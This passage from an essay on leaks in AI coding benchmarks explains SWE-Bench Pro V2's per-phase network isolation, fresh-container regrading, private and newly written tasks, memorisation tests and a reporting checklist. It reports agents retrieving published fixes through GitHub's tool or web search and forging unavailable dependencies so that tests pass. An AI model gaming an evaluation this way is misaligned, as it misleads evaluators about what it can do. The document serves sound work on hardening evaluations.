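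Adams and colleagues had trouble partly because one network rule covered the whole run. The agent's installer and the grader needed connections that the agent should not have had. Dan and colleagues solved this in SWE-Bench Pro V2 by setting access separately for each phase. The network is open during set-up and closed, except for the model endpoint, while the agent works. It opens again for grading because 32 tasks download dependencies while their tests run. Cursor's strict harness similarly restores the original Git history only when it scores the patch.

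The network should not reopen while anything the agent started is still running. *RecreationWorld* therefore ends the agent's processes and freezes its files before grading. Grading in a different container also works, because the agent's container never regains access. The patch still runs during the tests, now with network access. An evaluator could reduce this exposure by allowing only the addresses that the tests need, or by storing the test dependencies locally.

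### The SWE-Bench Pro V2 protocol

SWE-Bench Pro V2 combines these measures. Each run goes through the following steps.

1. The harness starts a container from a task image whose Git history no longer includes the fixing commit. It installs the agent while the network is open.
2. It closes the network except for the model endpoint. It also turns off the web tools in Claude Code and Codex, which would otherwise work from outside the container.
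3. The agent has 50 minutes. One minute before the limit, the harness stops it and saves its changes as a patch, whether or not it has finished.
4. The harness starts a fresh container from the same image and applies the patch there.
5. The grader restores the test files and sample data that the hidden tests rely on, adds the hidden tests and runs them.
6. If this grade differs from the one in the agent's own container, the harness grades the patch in two more fresh containers and takes the majority result.

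The original harness ran the tests where the agent had worked, so changes outside the patch could affect the grade. Some agents forged dependencies that they could not download, and regrading in a fresh container rejected the passes that relied on these forgeries. Regrading can't detect a forgery inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also audit the patches and trajectories.

Regrading can also reject an honest agent's patch, because the patch may depend on a package that the agent legitimately installed or built in its own container and that a clean one lacks. The instructions therefore need to specify what is available during grading. In V2, five tasks gained such details, for example an exact dependency version or a warning that there is no network. DeepSWE is graded the same way. According to Harbor's description of version 1.1, the agent commits its work, and the harness extracts the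 commits as a patch and tests it in a clean container.

The following table gives V2's resolve rates as of October 2026. The hard tasks are 51 of the 642 that at least two of five model families had failed.

| Model and effort | All 642 tasks (%) | 95% interval | Hard tasks (%) | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 99.4 | 98.4–99.8 | 98.0 | Claude Code |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 99.1 | 98.0–99.6 | 92.2 | Claude Code |
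| Kimi K3, max | 97.5 | 96.0–98.5 | 88.2 | mini-swe-agent |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 96.9 | 95.2–98.0 | 90.2 | Codex |
| GLM-5.3, max | 95.6 | 93.8–97.0 | 84.3 | mini-swe-agent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 95.5 | 93.6–96.8 | 82.4 | Codex |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 94.9 | 92.9–96.3 | 58.8 | mini-swe-agent |
| Claude Sonnet 5, xhigh | 93.2 | 91.4–94.9 | 88.2 | Claude Code |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, xhigh | 92.4 | 90.1–94.2 | 86.3 | Codex |
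| Inkling, xhigh | 89.9 | 87.3–92.0 | 56.9 | mini-swe-agent |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 87.2 | 84.4–89.6 | 52.9 | mini-swe-agent |

These scores are higher than most of those on the original benchmark, even though the agents could no longer look up the fix. The repairs to the tasks probably explain much of the rise. Of the original 731 tasks, V2 repaired 391 and dropped 89. In one task from vuls, a security scanner, the hidden test required an application's name without its `.app` ending, but the instructions never mentioned this rule. No agent had solved the task, but all five that Dan and colleagues compared solved it once the instructions included the rule. Repairing the grader also recovered failed runs. The old grader could not add the hidden tests if the agent had edited the same sample data, and 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had failed for that reason.

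OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found many of the original tasks defective, so repairs on this scale should raise scores regardless of network policy. Subtracting old scores from new ones therefore can't show the effect of V2's isolation. Measuring that effect requires running agents on the same repaired tasks with and without isolation.

### Tasks without a public fix

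An evaluator might avoid much of this work by choosing tasks whose fix isn't public. Three kinds of benchmark try to use such tasks, or at least tasks too recent to be in the models' training data, and they protect against different kinds of leak.

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep collecting recent issues. If developers merged a fix after a model's training data ended, the model can't have memorised it. But the fix is already on GitHub when the evaluation starts, so an agent with web access can retrieve it as easily as an old one. The protection against memorisation also expires as newer models are trained on later data, so evaluators have to keep replacing the tasks, which makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's.

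*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested how an issue's age and source project affect whether models can identify the file that needs changing. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 were given only the project's name and the issue's text. Depending on the model, accuracy was 60–76% on SWE-bench Verified, 50–68% on newer issues from the same projects, and at most 53% on issues from other popular projects. These results fit memorisation, but a model that knows a project well may also guess the file. Most of the newer issues postdated only the original SWE-bench dataset, so some may still have been in the models' training data. The smaller drop on newer issues is therefore a poor measure of how well using unseen issues would work as a remedy.

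Private code offers better protection against memorisation, as long as nobody trains on it. SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases supplied by start-ups. Deng and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The scores may have dropped because the code was less familiar or because the tasks were harder. If the repositories are private, as in CursorBench, an evaluator can also give agents web access, because the fix isn't online.

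Keeping code private doesn't by itself remove runtime leaks. Superconductor took its tasks from its own codebase, yet in 12 of the 49 runs where Rajendhran found retrieval, the agent had used GitHub's command-line tool or search. The top-ranked agent, Grok 4.5 in Cursor's harness, fell to eighth in the rerun. A private benchmark still needs a clean history, and the agent must not have credentials for the company's code host.

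The larger drawback of private code is that outsiders can't check the results. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) makes this objection to CursorBench and to Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE without disclosing what the tasks were or how they were vetted. Readers have to trust a company's claim about its own product and can't tell whether the private tasks are free of leaks or have fair tests.

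Newly written tasks come closest to removing both problems. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories, and no project has merged the solutions. AI Engineer reports that the typical repository has only one task, so familiarity with a few projects should help an agent less than on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Epoch AI, people wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does rather than how the code is arranged, and the agents run without internet access.

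Blocking internet access is still useful when tasks are original, because publishing a benchmark can leak its solutions. DeepSWE's task folders include a reference solution for reviewers. The harness withholds it from the agent, but an agent with open web access might find the published folder, and later models might train on it. A project's developers could also add the same feature themselves later. Original tasks are therefore safest when they are new or when their designers keep the solutions private.

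Writing tasks is also expensive, which keeps the sets small. With 113 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of up to about 9 points from the choice of tasks alone, and repeating the runs doesn't shrink it. The tasks are also less realistic, because their writers decided what would make a good test, whereas real issues come from users who needed something fixed. But OpenAI argues that developers write real issues, fixes and tests to collaborate with each other, so these often don't form a self-contained task. It calls for benchmarks that experienced developers build for the purpose.

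| Source of tasks | Does it stop runtime leaks? | Does it stop memorisation? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent public issues | No | Only for models trained before the fix | The tasks keep changing, so scores are hard to compare over time |
| Private code | Only with a clean history and no access to the code host | Yes, unless someone trains on it | Outsiders can't inspect or repeat the evaluation |
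| Newly written tasks | Yes, until someone publishes a solution | Yes, until a solution enters training data | Small, expensive sets, and less natural tasks |

### What isolation leaves untouched

A sealed container can't remove what the model already knows. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives examples of this from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to question one of these models and draw out what it remembered. Another model judged each answer, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

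GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a Django task's description and produced the exact fix, which makes a login function return early if the username or password is missing. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task and reproduced the task's text and a corrected pattern for checking usernames. Neither model had the repository or a network connection.

The third example is less convincing. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines from astropy, the astronomy library, almost word for word. But the reference fix deletes those lines, so they were in the project's code before the fix, and Opus could learn from the question that the change stopped a certain conversion. The answer proves that Opus remembered the file, but it may not have remembered the fix.

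Getting a model to recall a fix through determined questioning also doesn't show that it uses that memory in an ordinary run. One case from OpenAI comes closer to showing this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. A firewall or a cleaned-up repository history would not have prevented this.

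Recall also accounted for almost all the shortcuts that still worked when Ludwig and colleagues blocked the network. V2 has the same limitation because its projects and fixes, according to Dan and colleagues, are older than the models they tested. Opus 5's 99.4% is strong evidence that the model didn't need to look up the fixes during the run, but the figure doesn't show how many of them the model had seen before.

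Among models from early 2026 or before, OpenAI found memorisation much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But by April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI had warned of evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks in its announcement of GPT-5.5. Anthropic likewise reported in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks had flagged some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Evaluators can test for memorisation separately, as *RecreationWorld* does, and report a second score that excludes the tasks a model appears to have memorised.

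### When the web should stay open

Developers search the web every day, and an agent that can't may be much less useful at work than its offline score implies. Adams and colleagues call web search a vital ability and don't want to exclude it from what they measure. Some tasks can't be done without web access, such as one in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that requires downloading a video. Jain also accepts that broad access may be part of the task if an evaluation is meant to test how an agent uses the context around a codebase.

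The argument for allowing web access is strong for current work but weak for old bugs. The maintainer who fixed the page-count error could read Python's documentation and ask for advice, but couldn't download the fix because it didn't exist yet. An agent with web access can find that fix, an advantage it will rarely have on a new bug. Private or newly written tasks are better for measuring work with web access, because the agent can search freely without finding a ready-made solution. If an evaluator has to use public bugs, a local collection of documentation from before the base commit would preserve some of the realism.

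Some buyers may simply want to know whether an agent can get a problem solved by any means, including by finding an existing patch. An open-web score answers that question well, provided that nobody presents it as a measure of independent repair. The report should then contain enough detail for readers to tell the two apart. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* proposes a checklist that covers prompts, tools, network scope, source preparation and grading. Ganhotra adds the results of audits and a second score on any cleaner subset, and wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. Together with the faults found in earlier evaluations, these proposals suggest that a report should state:

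- the version of the benchmark and its task images, how much Git history they contain, and how the evaluator checked it;
- which addresses the agent could reach in each phase, and which web tools it had, including those that run on the model developer's servers;
- the full prompt, especially any rule about looking up existing fixes;
- the model, effort setting, harness version, time limit and number of attempts;
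- whether grading took place in the agent's container or a fresh one;
- how the evaluator audited the trajectories, how many runs tried to retrieve the fix and how many succeeded;
- the resolve rate with retrieved passes counted as successes and again with them counted as failures, or the results of a complete rerun with the leaks closed;
- the dates of the fixes compared with the end of the model's training data, and the results of any test for memorisation;
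- which tasks the evaluator repaired or excluded, and why.

Publishing the trajectories would let readers check many of these statements. An evaluator with private code may be unable to publish its trajectories, but could still let an outside auditor inspect a sample.
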